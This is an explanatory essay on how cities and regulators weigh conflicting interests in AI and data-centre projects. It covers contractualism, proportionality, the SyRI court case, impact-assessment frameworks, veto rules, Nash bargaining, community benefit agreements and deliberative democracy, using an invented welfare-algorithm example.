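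However, the framework would not have settled the argument about bias. Its indicators of fairness include false positive rates and false discovery rates, which led to opposite conclusions about Smart Check's first model, and it does not rank the two or set an acceptable level for either. Yurrita and colleagues accept that explaining a system well does not in itself resolve conflicts between values, and say the framework still needs testing in different settings.

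Its list of participants also leaves out group A, the residents who pay for the service and never apply. The list includes developers, auditors, experts in the relevant field and the people the system makes decisions about, who include groups B and C. A city that invited only the people on the list would not hear from 40 of the 100 people the project affects.

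## Rights and limits that a larger total cannot outweigh

A city that hears from those 40 residents still has to decide whether their savings can ever justify a wrongful investigation. Some philosophers and lawyers think certain harms should rule a project out before anyone counts its benefits. On their view, officials should first check every option against a set of limits, such as a ban on discrimination, and compare costs and benefits only among the options that pass.

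The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin likened rights to trump cards. A right gives little protection if it is just one item in a total, because a large enough benefit to other people will always override it. Limits also guard against biased forecasts. The department that wants a project usually estimates its benefits, and an optimistic estimate can make the total favor the project, but a prohibition applies whatever the estimate is.

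Limits need careful wording, though. In the invented impact matrix, even Drop leads to three wrongful investigations a year, so an absolute right against wrongful investigation would exclude all three options. A more workable limit would concern how officials treat people. For example, the city could refuse any system whose decisions applicants can barely contest. This would exclude Deploy, which rated "poor" on this criterion, but allow Drop, rated "fair", and Modify, rated "good". Modify would then beat Drop by 550 points to 455.

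*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment to the EU's AI Act, sets a limit of this kind. Since 2 December 2026 it has prohibited AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, however many users enjoy them. If a provider did not intend its image generator for this purpose, the ban applies only if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Regulators must therefore still judge how much protection is reasonable. The legislators also defended the ban as a proportionate restriction on free expression and business, so they had considered competing interests before they set the limit.

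### Comparing complaints one person at a time

In his 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave an influential account of why some harms should not be added up. According to his theory, *contractualism*, an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. People object to a principle on their own behalf and cannot strengthen their objections by adding other people's. One therefore compares the strongest individual objection to permitting an act with the strongest individual objection to forbidding it.

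Scanlon imagines a technician, Jones, trapped in the transmitter room of a television station and receiving painful electric shocks. To free him, the station would have to interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. The interruption would harm each viewer far less than the shocks are harming Jones, so the station should free him at once, however many people are watching.

In the invented example, one can measure each person's complaint about an option by how far it leaves them below their own best option:

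| Loss per person | Deploy | Modify | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (40 people) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Group B (35 people) | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Group C (25 people) | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Largest individual loss | 5 | 2 | 5 |

Modify has the smallest maximum individual loss, and this would still be true if group A had 400 members. If the supplier could not make the modifications, however, each person in group C would lose five points if the city deployed the system, and each person in group B would lose five if it did not. A rule that counts only the largest individual loss would not favor either option.

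In Scanlon's theory, the strength of a complaint can also depend on how badly off the person would be. Group C would fall to 1 with the system, while group B would be at 3 without it, so C's complaint is stronger. Group C could add that a false accusation by the authorities is worse than a delay that causes an equal loss. Group B might answer that the city also runs the slow procedure and is responsible for the harm it does. If the complaints turned out to be equally strong, Scanlon would let group size break the tie, and the city should deploy the system because B has 35 members and C has 25. The verdict therefore depends on whether the two losses are equally serious, which cannot be determined from the numbers alone.

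### Many small harms against one large harm

Critics object that contractualism ignores numbers when they plainly matter. Suppose one applicant would lose five points if a city used a system, and a thousand applicants would lose four points each if the city dropped it. Under contractualism, the city should drop the system because the single applicant has the largest complaint. Many people find this hard to accept, and the philosopher Derek Parfit urged Scanlon to give up his ban on adding complaints together. Alastair Norcross, another critic, pointed out that most people accept speed limits that lead to some deaths so that millions of others can travel faster.

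Frances Kamm and Alex Voorhoeve have defended versions of a middle position that allows adding up claims only if they are close enough in strength to the strongest claim on the other side. If "close enough" means at least half as strong, the thousand applicants outweigh the one, but no number of football fans outweighs Jones.

The same rule changes the choice between Deploy and Modify. Each person in group C would lose three points under Deploy, while under Modify each person in group B would lose two and each person in group A would lose one. Group A's claims are less than half as strong as group C's, so they do not count. Group C's 75 points then outweigh group B's 70, and the city should choose Modify. If claims a third as strong also counted, group A's 40 points would be added to group B's 70, and Deploy would win by 110 to 75. Someone still has to choose the threshold, and a member of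 group A could fairly ask why it should be a half.

The middle position also faces an objection based on small steps. If enough losses of four points outweigh one loss of five, enough losses of three outweigh one of four, and so on, then enough trivial losses seem to outweigh a grave one. To avoid this conclusion, defenders must deny that outweighing carries over from one step to the next, which makes their rule harder to apply to a long list of options.

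Johann Frick and other contractualists reply to the speed-limit objection by looking at people's prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed. Each driver may gain more from faster travel than they lose from a slightly higher risk of death, and so may have no complaint. Suppose the 60 applicants in groups B and C all face the same risk. As in the discussion of Harsanyi's theorem, each can expect 5.08 points from Deploy and 4.25 from Drop. Group A gains too, so nobody could complain if the city deployed the system. This reasoning would also favor Deploy over Modify, because Modify would raise an applicant's prospects by only 0.08 points and leave each taxpayer one point worse off.

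This answer is inadequate for a welfare office. The city knows that 25 people will end up at 1, and they will suffer just as much whether or not anyone can name them in advance. The risks may also be unequal, as they were for full-time parents in Amsterdam, and an average over all applicants would then understate the risk to some applicants.

### The proportionality test

Courts also have to decide when a public benefit justifies an intrusion on individuals. Constitutional courts in many countries use a *proportionality test*, which has four requirements:

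1. **Legitimate aim.** The government must have a purpose that can justify limiting the right.
2. **Suitability.** The measure must help to achieve that purpose.
3. **Necessity.** No less intrusive measure would achieve it equally well.
4. **Balance.** The benefit must be important enough to justify the intrusion.

In the invented example, shorter waits and lower costs are legitimate aims. Deploy is suitable because it cuts the average wait from 30 days to five. It also passes a strict test of necessity, because the less intrusive option, Modify, cuts the wait only to 12 days and saves half as much money. Deploy would fail if a judge required the alternative to be only reasonably effective, but that judge would already be trading speed for privacy.

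Applying the requirement of balance means making that trade openly. Compared with Modify, Deploy saves another €30,000 a year and seven days per decision, but it also causes 12 more wrongful investigations a year and uses six more items of data on each applicant. Somebody has to decide whether the savings justify the extra investigations and data use, which is the kind of weighing that limits were meant to avoid.

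The German legal theorist Robert Alexy tried to make this step more orderly. In a simplified version of his formula, a judge grades the intrusion and the benefit as light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4), and multiplies each by a figure for how reliable the evidence is:

weight = (intrusion × reliability) ÷ (benefit × reliability)

A result above 1 counts against the measure. If a serious intrusion is certain and an equally serious benefit is only plausible, with a reliability of one half, the result is 4 ÷ (4 × ½) = 2 and the measure fails. Well-established harms can therefore outweigh doubtful benefits, but the judge must still decide which grade to give. The formula also doesn't settle whether a benefit becomes more serious when it reaches more people, a point on which Scanlon and the utilitarians disagree.

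The proportionality test protects people better than simply adding up benefits and harms, because the government has to justify any intrusion on a right and cannot use a measure that is useless or needlessly harsh. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected that rights lose their special force once judges weigh them against public goods, and he was partly right. But European law also exempts some protections from balancing. The ban on torture has no exceptions, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids any limitation that destroys the essence of a right.

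### The Hague court and SyRI

The Dutch government used SyRI, short for *Systeem Risico Indicatie*, to look for fraud involving benefits, taxes and labour law. Agencies could combine 17 categories of data about the residents of a neighbourhood, including their debts, education and pensions. A processing body replaced names with codes and compared the records with a secret risk model, which gave points for each warning sign. If someone's score reached a fixed threshold, the labour inspectorate received their file, removed apparent false alarms and selected people for a "risk report". A report could stay on a register for two years, and nobody had to tell the person about it.

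Civil rights groups sued the state, and the trade union federation FNV joined them. The Hague District Court (2020) judged the case under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and allows only interference that is "necessary in a democratic society".

Both sides agreed that preventing fraud was a legitimate aim. The claimants denied that there was a pressing social need for SyRI, arguing that its projects had produced no results and that public attitudes to it were negative or reserved. The court disagreed, citing undisputed estimates of the damage, including €153 million in social security fraud. It also held that the state did not have to prove SyRI's effectiveness in advance. A commentary in OpenGlobalRights calls the court's acceptance of the need somewhat disappointing. *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* (Vervloesem,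 2020) cites research by the newspaper de Volkskrant which found that no SyRI investigation had detected new fraud. If that is right, a stricter test of suitability might have ended the case before the court weighed the competing interests.

SyRI failed because the court found no fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting private life. The court had several connected reasons:

- The state kept the risk model and its indicators secret, so neither the people it flagged nor the judges could check how it worked.
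- By the state's own account, agencies had used SyRI only in "problem districts". The court saw a risk of bias against poorer people and those with an immigration background, and could not tell whether the safeguards were sufficient.
- The law allowed so many kinds of data that the judges found it hard to imagine any personal data it excluded.
- Each agency assessed the need for its own data, and no independent body reviewed a whole project in advance. The committee that advised the minister consisted of agencies with an interest in fighting fraud.

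The court held that without more openness and independent review, nobody could conclude that the intrusion was proportionate. It did not decide that privacy was worth more than €153 million. In effect, it required a minimum standard of verification, however large the savings. This kind of limit is attractive for a divided community, because people can agree that someone should be able to check a system even if they disagree about how much privacy to give up for it.

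The limit is also fairly easy to satisfy. The court said that risk profiling does not in itself violate Article 8. It deprived the SyRI rules of legal force for the claimants and the people they represented, but refused to order the state to publish its risk models or destroy the data. Maranke Wieringa, a researcher at Utrecht University, told Vervloesem that a second version would probably be the same system with less secrecy. Smart Check met some of the court's concerns because its model was open to inspection and used only 15 variables. But the Amsterdam council's objection that the intrusion was disproportionate would have remained. The SyRI judgment offers little guidance on how much intrusion a transparent system may cause for a modest benefit.

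### What official assessments require when groups disagree

Few AI projects reach a court. Officials more often complete an impact assessment, a structured record of whom a project may affect and how. Suppose that a city consults all three groups about Deploy. Groups A and B approve, and group C objects. Under five prominent frameworks, the objection would have the following consequences:

| Framework | Whom must officials consult? | Who decides? | Must they answer objections? | Can a finding stop the project? |
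|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Nobody | The organisation using the system | No | Not under Article 27 itself |
| Council of Europe, HUDERIA | Nobody; consultation is optional | The authorities or the project team | No | Only if they choose to stop |
| ISO/IEC 42005:2025 | Nobody by law; guidance only | The organisation | No | Only under the organisation's own rules |
| UNESCO, Ethical Impact Assessment | Nobody by law; guidance encourages it | The organisation | No | Not with legal force |
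| Canada, Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Government lawyers; outside groups are optional | The department, or ministers for the highest risks | No | Yes, if a required approval is missing |

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires public bodies and some private companies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use certain high-risk systems. They must list the groups likely to be affected, the specific risks to each, the arrangements for human oversight and what they will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. They must then send the results to a national supervisor. The city would have to name group C and describe the danger to it, but could deploy the system without replying to the group's objection. Other parts of the Act prohibit some uses and allow supervisors to act against dangerous systems, so they can still stop a project.

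The European Union has amended the Act to postpone the duty from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include assessing eligibility for public benefits. For systems that public authorities already use, the deadline is 2 August 2030. The same amendment allows organisations to refer to, or copy from, an existing data protection assessment where it already meets one of the duties. This avoids paperwork, but *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, warns that it could narrow the assessment to data protection risks. In the example, such an assessment might cover the 15 items of data on each applicant but miss the income that people in group C lose while they wait for an investigator.

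The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) is voluntary guidance on risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Early on, the project team considers whether the benefits outweigh the risks and whether the use is incompatible with human rights. Incompatibility with human rights is a limit, but the team applies it to its own project. If the team decides to consult, the guidance directs it to people who face disproportionate risks or have little influence over the system. Group C would fit that description, but the procedure has no step for resolving a disagreement between C and the other groups.

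HUDERIA tells teams to prefer avoiding harm, then reducing it, then restoring people to their earlier situation, and to pay compensation only when the other measures are impossible or ineffective. The Kaldor-Hicks test does not require anyone to avoid harm or to compensate those harmed.

ISO/IEC 42005:2025 is an international standard that organisations can use to assess an AI system's effects on individuals and society. Each organisation sets its own thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses. If its rules prohibit a use, the assessment may end the project, but the organisation can also change the rules. UNESCO published its Ethical Impact Assessment in 2023, mainly for public bodies that buy AI systems. It begins with a proportionality screening, in which the team explains its aim and why it needs AI to achieve it. The assessment supports a non-binding 2021 UNESCO recommendation against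 using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance.

Canada's federal government has gone furthest in attaching consequences to the result of an assessment. Departments must answer a questionnaire before they use automated systems to make or support many kinds of decisions about people. Their answers produce a score that places the system at one of four levels. At levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision, and a level IV system also needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. Departments must publish their results and give people a way to challenge decisions.

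But a department that earns at least 80 per cent of the available points for reducing risk has its score cut by 15 per cent. A system with a raw score of 54 per cent would drop from level III to level II, where software may make the decision alone. Consulting outside groups earns points whether or not those groups approve, so a department could in principle benefit from asking group C for its view and ignoring the answer.

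Evidence on how such assessments work in practice is limited, and there is none yet for Article 27. In the SyRI case, the state relied on one data protection assessment of the whole law and made none for individual projects. It completed that assessment before current EU data protection rules took effect, and the Hague District Court could not tell whether it met the current standard. Amsterdam was more thorough. Its data protection officer, Personal Data Commission and outside consultants all approved Smart Check, but their reviews did not resolve the Participation Council's objections, and the city stopped the project only after a live pilot.

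In Canada, coverage by impact assessments appears patchy. In 2024 Joanna Redden of Western University released a register of 303 automated tools, nearly all in the federal government, when departments had published fewer than two dozen assessments. The comparison overstates the gap, since the rules do not cover every tool, but the published assessments clearly gave an incomplete picture of what the government was using. After studying impact assessments in several fields, Jacob Metcalf and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that assessors choose which effects to measure, and that these may not match the harms people experience.

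Several organisations have tried to strengthen the European process. CECU, a Spanish consumer federation, criticises the duty's narrow scope and minimal procedural safeguards in *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), and calls for active public participation. *Proposing PaFRIA* describes a participatory version of the assessment and notes that the Act's preamble already suggests involving stakeholders. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, gives public bodies a five-phase procedure. These proposals could give officials better information about what group C stands to lose, but they are voluntary, and a city that follows them can still deploy the system over group C's objection.

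## Vetoes, bargaining and compensation

Group C would be better protected if the city needed its consent. Some people think a project is acceptable only if every affected group agrees to it, or would agree after changes or compensation. On this view, officials don't have to decide whether one person's gain outweighs another's loss, because each group judges for itself whether the project is good enough.

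In the example, a unanimity rule would require the city to choose Drop, because group C loses from both Deploy and Modify and would refuse them. But the rule protects C only because the city has not yet deployed anything. If the system were already running, groups A and B would refuse to modify or remove it, and C would stay at 1. Every move between the three options makes somebody worse off, so unanimity preserves whichever option the city starts with.

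Requiring unanimity also rewards people who hold out. If 99 residents have agreed to a project, the last one can demand a large payment for agreeing too. A threshold slightly below unanimity makes this harder, but any threshold up to 75 votes leaves C unprotected.

### Collective consent

Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, look for rules between majority voting and unanimity. Each person scores the options and says which ones are acceptable. The rule then produces a list of options to which society consents, which may include all of them or none, and somebody else chooses from the list. Dong and colleagues give three reasons to leave an option off:

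1. **Insufficient support.** Too few people find it acceptable.
2. **Minority protection.** It would come at the disproportionate expense of a minority that shares an objection to it.
3. **A clearly better alternative.** For example, everyone accepts another option, while some people reject this one.

Suppose people in the example accept any option that leaves them at 5 or higher. Group A accepts all three options, B accepts Deploy and Modify, and C accepts only Drop. Deploy and Modify have 75 supporters each and Drop has 65, so all three would pass a majority threshold. If people also accepted a 4, everyone would accept Modify, and the city would have to rule out Deploy and Drop because there would be a clearly better alternative.

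To protect minorities, Dong and colleagues adapt the *proportional veto core*, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. Under Moulin's rule, a coalition with a share *s* of the voters can block an option if all its members prefer a fraction greater than 1 − *s* of the options to it. A quarter of the voters can therefore block roughly the quarter of the options they consider worst. Moulin proved that at least one option always remains unblocked, according to *Computing the proportional veto core* (2020).

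The adapted version, the *disapproval veto core*, also requires every member of the coalition to find the option unacceptable. Under Moulin's original rule, A and B could block Modify. Together they have 75 per cent of the voters, and they prefer Deploy, which is a third of the options and exceeds the required quarter. They could also block Drop, leaving only Deploy. With the extra requirement, they cannot block Modify, because they find it acceptable.

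Group C, with 25 per cent of the voters, still cannot block Deploy. Its members would have to prefer more than 75 per cent of the options to Deploy, and they prefer only two out of three. Group B, with 35 per cent, can block Drop if its members prefer more than 65 per cent of the options to it. They prefer two out of three, which is enough. The rule therefore excludes Drop, the only option that unanimity would allow.

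If the city were considering five options and C preferred the other four to Deploy, C could block Deploy, because four-fifths is more than three-quarters. With four options, C could not block it, because the other three would make up exactly three-quarters. The harm to C would be the same in each case, but C's power to prevent it depends on how many options somebody puts on the list.

This limit exists because, if any quarter of the voters could block one option out of three, three such groups could block everything. But it also makes the rule easy to manipulate. An official could give C a veto by listing two more versions of the manual procedure. A supplier could then take the veto away by replacing one of those additions with an even worse version of Deploy. C would prefer only three of the five options to the original Deploy, and could block only the worse version. The rule is therefore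 better suited to choosing among hundreds of possible settings for a model than among three proposals from a city department.

The disapproval veto core can also let through an option that almost nobody accepts, if its opponents disagree about the alternatives. Dong and colleagues therefore propose an *approval-weighted veto core*, which gives opponents more power when an option has few supporters. A coalition that rejects an option can block it if

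coalition's size ÷ number of people who accept the option > 1 − share of options the whole coalition prefers to it

For group C and Deploy, the left side is 25 ÷ 75 and the right side is 1 − 2/3. Both equal one-third, so C falls just short of blocking Deploy. If one person in A or B stopped accepting Deploy, C could block it. Under this version, no option survives if more than half of the voters reject it.

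Dong and colleagues compared the rules on five datasets. The first contained 319 cases in which people had ranked four AI responses to an ethical question and could mark responses as unacceptable. The others covered political elections, priorities for kidney transplants, choices for self-driving cars and artificial votes. In 50 of the 319 AI response cases and 37 of the 60 kidney cases, a simple majority threshold let through options that a minority should have been able to block. In 52 of the AI response cases and all 60 kidney cases, the disapproval veto core let through options that fewer than half of the people accepted.

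The approval-weighted version made neither mistake, as is mathematically guaranteed. However, it often let through options that some people rejected when another option had everyone's approval, and preventing this required an additional rule. The tests show how often the simpler rules fail, but not whether people would consider the results fair. For the kidney and self-driving car data, the researchers used people's estimated priorities to infer which options they would accept, instead of asking them. They also assumed that everyone answers honestly, although members of C could gain by calling a tolerable option unacceptable.

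### Bargaining from a fallback

A group with a veto can also offer to give it up in return for something. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution to such bargaining problems. It starts from the *disagreement point*, which is what each party gets if the talks fail. Among the deals that leave every party better off than that, the *Nash bargaining solution* is the one with the largest product of gains. For three groups, the product is

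(u_A − d_A) × (u_B − d_B) × (u_C − d_C)

where *u* is a group's wellbeing under the deal and *d* is its wellbeing at the disagreement point.

Suppose the city finds two new designs that would make everyone better off than under Drop. The first raises wellbeing by 1 point for each person in A, 3 in B and 1 in C, so the product of the gains is 3. The second raises it by 2, 4 and 0.2 points, for a product of 1.6. The Nash solution is the first design because its product is larger, although the second adds more wellbeing in total. Measuring one group's wellbeing on a scale with twice as many points would double both products without changing the choice, so nobody has to compare wellbeing between groups.

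None of the original options makes C better off than Drop, so without transfers there is no deal. Now suppose that people could transfer wellbeing to each other one for one, as they can transfer money. Under Deploy, A and B gain a total of 255 points over Drop and C loses 125, which leaves a surplus of 130. If the three groups bargain as equal parties, the Nash solution gives each a third of the surplus, or about 43 points. A and B would therefore transfer about 168 points to C, enough to cover its loss and give it an equal share. If all 100 people bargain as individuals, each gains 1.3 points, and C receives about 158 in total. The Kaldor-Hicks test requires only that such compensation be possible, but here C can refuse the project until it is actually compensated.

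The size of the payment depends heavily on what happens if the talks fail. With an equal split by group, the results are:

| If the talks fail | Surplus to share | Payment to group C | Each C member's level after the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city drops the system | 130 | 168 | 7.7 |
| The city drops or deploys it, with equal chances | 65 | 84 | 4.4 |
| The city deploys it anyway | 0 | 0 | 1 |

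The city deploys the system in all three cases, and only the payment changes. So a fair procedure for dividing the surplus does not by itself make the deal fair. Someone first has to decide whether C is entitled to be free of the system or has to pay others to remove it, and Nash's theory takes the answer as given.

Even with Drop as the fallback, an equal split preserves earlier inequalities. Members of C end up at 7.7 and members of B at about 4.2, mainly because B started at 3 and C at 6. A prioritarian would object that B needs the extra points more.

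### Benefit agreements for data centres

Developers of data centres, which house the computers that run AI systems, increasingly bargain with the communities that host them. Under a *community benefits agreement*, the developer makes legally binding promises, usually including payments, and the community agrees to support the project or at least not to oppose it. Brookings' *Why community benefit agreements are necessary for data centers* (2026) argues that these agreements can address residents' concerns and give residents a larger share of the benefits.

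The Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground* compares ten agreements, nine of which it obtained through public records requests. They differ greatly in what each side gives:

| Place | Developer's main commitments | Local government's main concessions |
|---|---|---|
| Lancaster, Pennsylvania | $20.25 million and a limit on water use | No tax breaks in the agreement |
| Cedar Rapids, Iowa | $18 million | A 70% tax rebate for 20 years, worth an estimated $529 million |
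| Festus, Missouri | $45 million | Reduced taxes on equipment for 25 years |
| St. Louis, Missouri | Almost $16 million | No tax breaks |
| Frederick County, Maryland | Over $110 million, less drinking water and lower noise | Frozen zoning rules during construction |

The federation says that a community fund should receive at least as much as the local government gives up in tax. Cedar Rapids' deal falls far short of that standard. But the standard assumes that the developer would have built there without the rebate. If it would have gone elsewhere, the city's alternative was no data centre and no tax from it. Cedar Rapids could then be better off with the deal, since it expects up to $1 billion in property tax before the rebate is deducted. The rebate's real cost therefore depends on what the developer would otherwise have done, which the city may not know and the developer has little reason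 to reveal.

Bargaining can also change the project itself. In Frederick County, the developer will reduce the planned density by about 3.3 million square feet and cut its use of drinking water by 80 per cent once a reclaimed water system is ready, according to Conduit Street's *Frederick Secures $110M Community Benefits Agreement for Data Center Campus* (2026). The developer also accepted a noise limit of 55 decibels at the boundary instead of the 70 that zoning would have allowed. Such terms help the people who would have lived with the noise, whereas a payment to the county may not reach them.

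Most agreements are weaker on such points. The federation found that environmental terms were less common than financial ones, and often vague, optional or hard to enforce. It also concluded that none of the ten agreements has binding job requirements, but its own details contradict this. In Warrenton, Missouri, for example, the developer owes extra payments if it creates fewer than 70 jobs.

Lancaster's agreement shows how much can depend on the wording. The City of Lancaster's *About the Community Benefits Agreement* tells residents that the data centres cannot exceed existing noise levels at nearby homes and parks. Columbia Law School's *Community Benefits Agreements and Data Center Development* notes that the contract sets no decibel limit and applies its noise limit to each of the two sites separately. Both sites could comply while their combined noise exceeded the existing level. The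 data centres must also use clean energy, but the owners can comply by buying renewable energy credits.

The people who sign an agreement are often not the ones the project harms. WRI's *Powering Progress* distinguishes public agreements from private ones, which developers sign with coalitions of residents, unions and other local groups. Lancaster's is a public agreement, and a residents' group, Lancaster Stands Up, said it received a version of the text only two days before the city council voted. The committee that decides how to spend about half the money has no direct community representative. Residents also cannot meaningfully consent to terms they have not seen, and the Federation of American Scientists' *What's with all the secret data center agreements?* (2026) says that officials often negotiate behind closed doors under non-disclosure agreements.

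The money may also go to people who lose little. In Warrenton, the developer will pay $45 million to the sheriff's department and $100,000 to the school district. Festus took a more direct approach for some of the nearest residents by letting owners of certain homes within 1,000 feet of the site sell through a buyout programme. In the invented example, the city could accept 168 points on behalf of group C and spend them on a park for everyone. If everyone used the park equally, C would receive about a quarter of the benefit and would still be far worse off than under Drop.

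The council of Olyphant, a borough in Pennsylvania, voted 5–2 in November 2026 to settle with a data centre developer and accept a $101 million benefits agreement. Bolus (2026), in *Olyphant Council sides with data center developer over pleas from residents*, reports that the agreement leaves out the local school district. Refusing the settlement would have meant continuing the dispute, with no guarantee that the borough could keep the project out. A council in that position may accept terms that its residents would reject if they could choose to have no data centre.

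In Hazle Township, also in Pennsylvania, another developer proposed a $165 million package that included $10,000 for every eligible household (The Sunday Dispatch, *Project Hazlenut developer anounces $165 million community benefits package proposal*, 2026). According to Tyson's *Data center developer offers $10,000 checks to 4,500 households* (2026), many residents rejected the offer because they feared noise and falling property values and distrusted the developer. Some worried that the money was a bribe.

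### When offers of money backfire

A household that turns down $10,000 may expect to lose more than that on the value of its home. If so, a larger offer could win its consent. But some people may think the matter should not be for sale, and a larger offer could make them angrier. Psychologists call values that people refuse to trade for material benefits *sacred values*, whether or not they are religious.

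Philip Tetlock and other psychologists studied such refusals in laboratory experiments, mostly with North American students and invented scenarios. Participants tended to be outraged when asked to trade a sacred value for money, but were more willing to trade one sacred value for another. Their commitments also changed fairly easily, which led to the suggestion that these values are only "pseudosacred" and that people will compromise if the price is high enough.

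In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested this idea by surveying 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, about half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They classed people as "moral absolutists" if they rejected any compromise on the relevant issue, however much their own people would benefit. Forty-six per cent of the settlers, 54 per cent of the students and about 80 per cent of the refugees met this definition.

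Each participant then responded to one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, chosen at random. In one experiment, the settlers saw these versions:

- **Basic deal:** Israel would give up 99 per cent of the West Bank, there would be two states, and Israel would not absorb any refugees.
- **Deal with money:** The United States would also pay Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years.
- **Deal with a symbolic concession:** Palestinians would also give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them.

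Other experiments followed the same pattern. For example, some students considered giving up Palestinian sovereignty over East Jerusalem, with or without a payment of $1,000 a year to each Palestinian family for ten years. Some versions offered a life free of violence instead of money.

Among people who opposed compromise but were not absolutists, the added benefit reduced opposition, as an economist would expect. Among absolutists, it increased both outrage and support for violent opposition. Symbolic concessions reduced both among absolutists, cutting the odds that a student would express intense anger and disgust by about half and the odds that a settler would strongly support violence by about three-quarters. The concessions did not seem to make participants more confident that the deal would succeed, so confidence is unlikely to explain why opposition fell.

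Random assignment makes it fairly clear that the added offers caused these changes. It is less clear that sacred values explain why absolutists responded differently from everyone else, since the two groups may have differed in other ways. The study also measured what people said about imaginary deals, not what they would do if their leaders signed a real one.

In *Reframing Sacred Values*, Atran and Axelrod stress that the research surveyed random samples of the populations in a real conflict, whereas earlier studies commonly relied on American student volunteers. Atran later reported, in a summary published by Library of Social Science (2018), that material offers can also backfire among Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians. An extract in The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012) adds that this happened with some values that did not begin as religious, such as Iran's right to nuclear capability.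 These reports come from the original team, so they are not independent replications.

A dispute over a welfare algorithm or a data centre is very different from a war over land. Officials should not assume that opponents hold sacred values, especially since calling an objection sacred can be an excuse for not improving a poor offer. They can ask opponents whether any change or payment would make the project acceptable, much as Ginges and colleagues did to identify absolutists. If they say yes, bargaining may work. If they say no, offering more money may do harm, and another kind of concession may be worth trying. Amsterdam, for example, could have promised the Participation Council that it would not use algorithms on benefit recipients without the council's agreement. That would have addressed the council's objection about democratic control, which no payment could have done, but it would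 also have given the council a veto over Smart Check.

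## Deliberation as a way to judge a project

Deliberative democrats think that people who impose a decision on others owe them reasons, and that a good verdict rests on reasons the affected people can accept. They therefore object to rules that let one group veto a project, or a majority approve one, without giving a reason.

The philosopher Joshua Cohen gave this idea its classic form in 1989. On his view, a decision is legitimate only if free and equal people could agree to it after reasoning together. Jürgen Habermas applied a similar test to laws, which need the possible assent of all citizens in a properly constituted public discussion. Both tests concern what people *could* accept, so an official might be tempted to apply them alone at a desk. The political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, in *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, rule this out, because they require the discussion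 to take place in public. They give deliberative democracy four features:

1. Citizens and officials give one another reasons that people looking for fair terms of cooperation could not reasonably reject.
2. Everyone can understand the reasons. Officials may rely on experts if the experts explain the basis of their conclusions and the public has some independent ground for trusting them.
3. The discussion ends in a decision that binds everyone for a time.
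4. People can challenge the decision later.

Under the second requirement, a city could not justify an investigation just by saying the applicant scored above 0.56. It would have to explain what the score measures and why that is grounds for suspicion. Amsterdam could have done this with Smart Check because people could inspect how it worked, but the Dutch state could not have done it with SyRI because the risk model was secret.

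Deliberative democrats also doubt that views formed without discussion are worth adding up. A resident in group A may support Deploy after hearing only that it saves money. If the resident then learns what 25 applicants would lose and still supports it, the vote is at least based on a judgement about the conflict. This objection is strong against opinion polls and quick votes, but weaker against adding up wellbeing, because a utilitarian can count group C's losses whether or not anyone in group A has heard of them.

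Gutmann and Thompson expect the losers to accept a decision more readily if others have judged their claims on merit rather than bargaining power. In the bargaining example, group C's compensation ranged from 168 points to nothing, depending only on what would happen if the talks failed. Deliberation does not remove such differences in power. Crooked Timber's *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (2009) recounts Cohen's own warning that firms able to move their investments cheaply are unlikely to accept the discipline of reasoning with workers about labour standards.

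### Agreement for different reasons

People with different values can support the same decision. John Rawls called this an *overlapping consensus* and hoped it could support the basic institutions of a society whose members disagree about religion and morality. For example, a Christian may support religious toleration because each person answers to God for their own beliefs, and a follower of John Stuart Mill may support it because individuality matters.

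Rawls wanted each side to accept an arrangement for moral reasons. If people accept it only because it suits them for now, they may abandon it when the balance of power changes. Suppose all three groups want a second caseworker to check every flag. If group A wants this only because needless investigations cost money, it may withdraw its support when investigations become cheaper.

Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, doubt that the overlap extends very far. The usual defenders of toleration in such examples are all liberals of some kind, and Rawls counted people as "reasonable" only if they accepted basic liberal principles, which makes agreement much easier to find because it excludes the people least likely to agree.

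The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *incompletely theorised agreement* is a closer model for a single AI project. People agree on a particular measure and leave their deeper principles out of it. Such an agreement is easier to reach than Rawls's consensus, but people may have no shared principle to turn to when the supplier changes the system.

### Agreement on what the dispute is about

Dryzek and Niemeyer look for agreement at another level. People may reach meta-agreement, which the two authors call "meta-consensus", while still disagreeing about what to do. It can concern values, beliefs or options:

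| Subject | Full agreement | Meta-agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Everyone gives priority to the same value | Each side accepts that the other's values are legitimate |
| Beliefs | Everyone expects the same effects | Each side accepts that the other's beliefs are credible and relevant |
| Options | Everyone prefers the same option | Everyone agrees which options are acceptable, or how they relate to one another |

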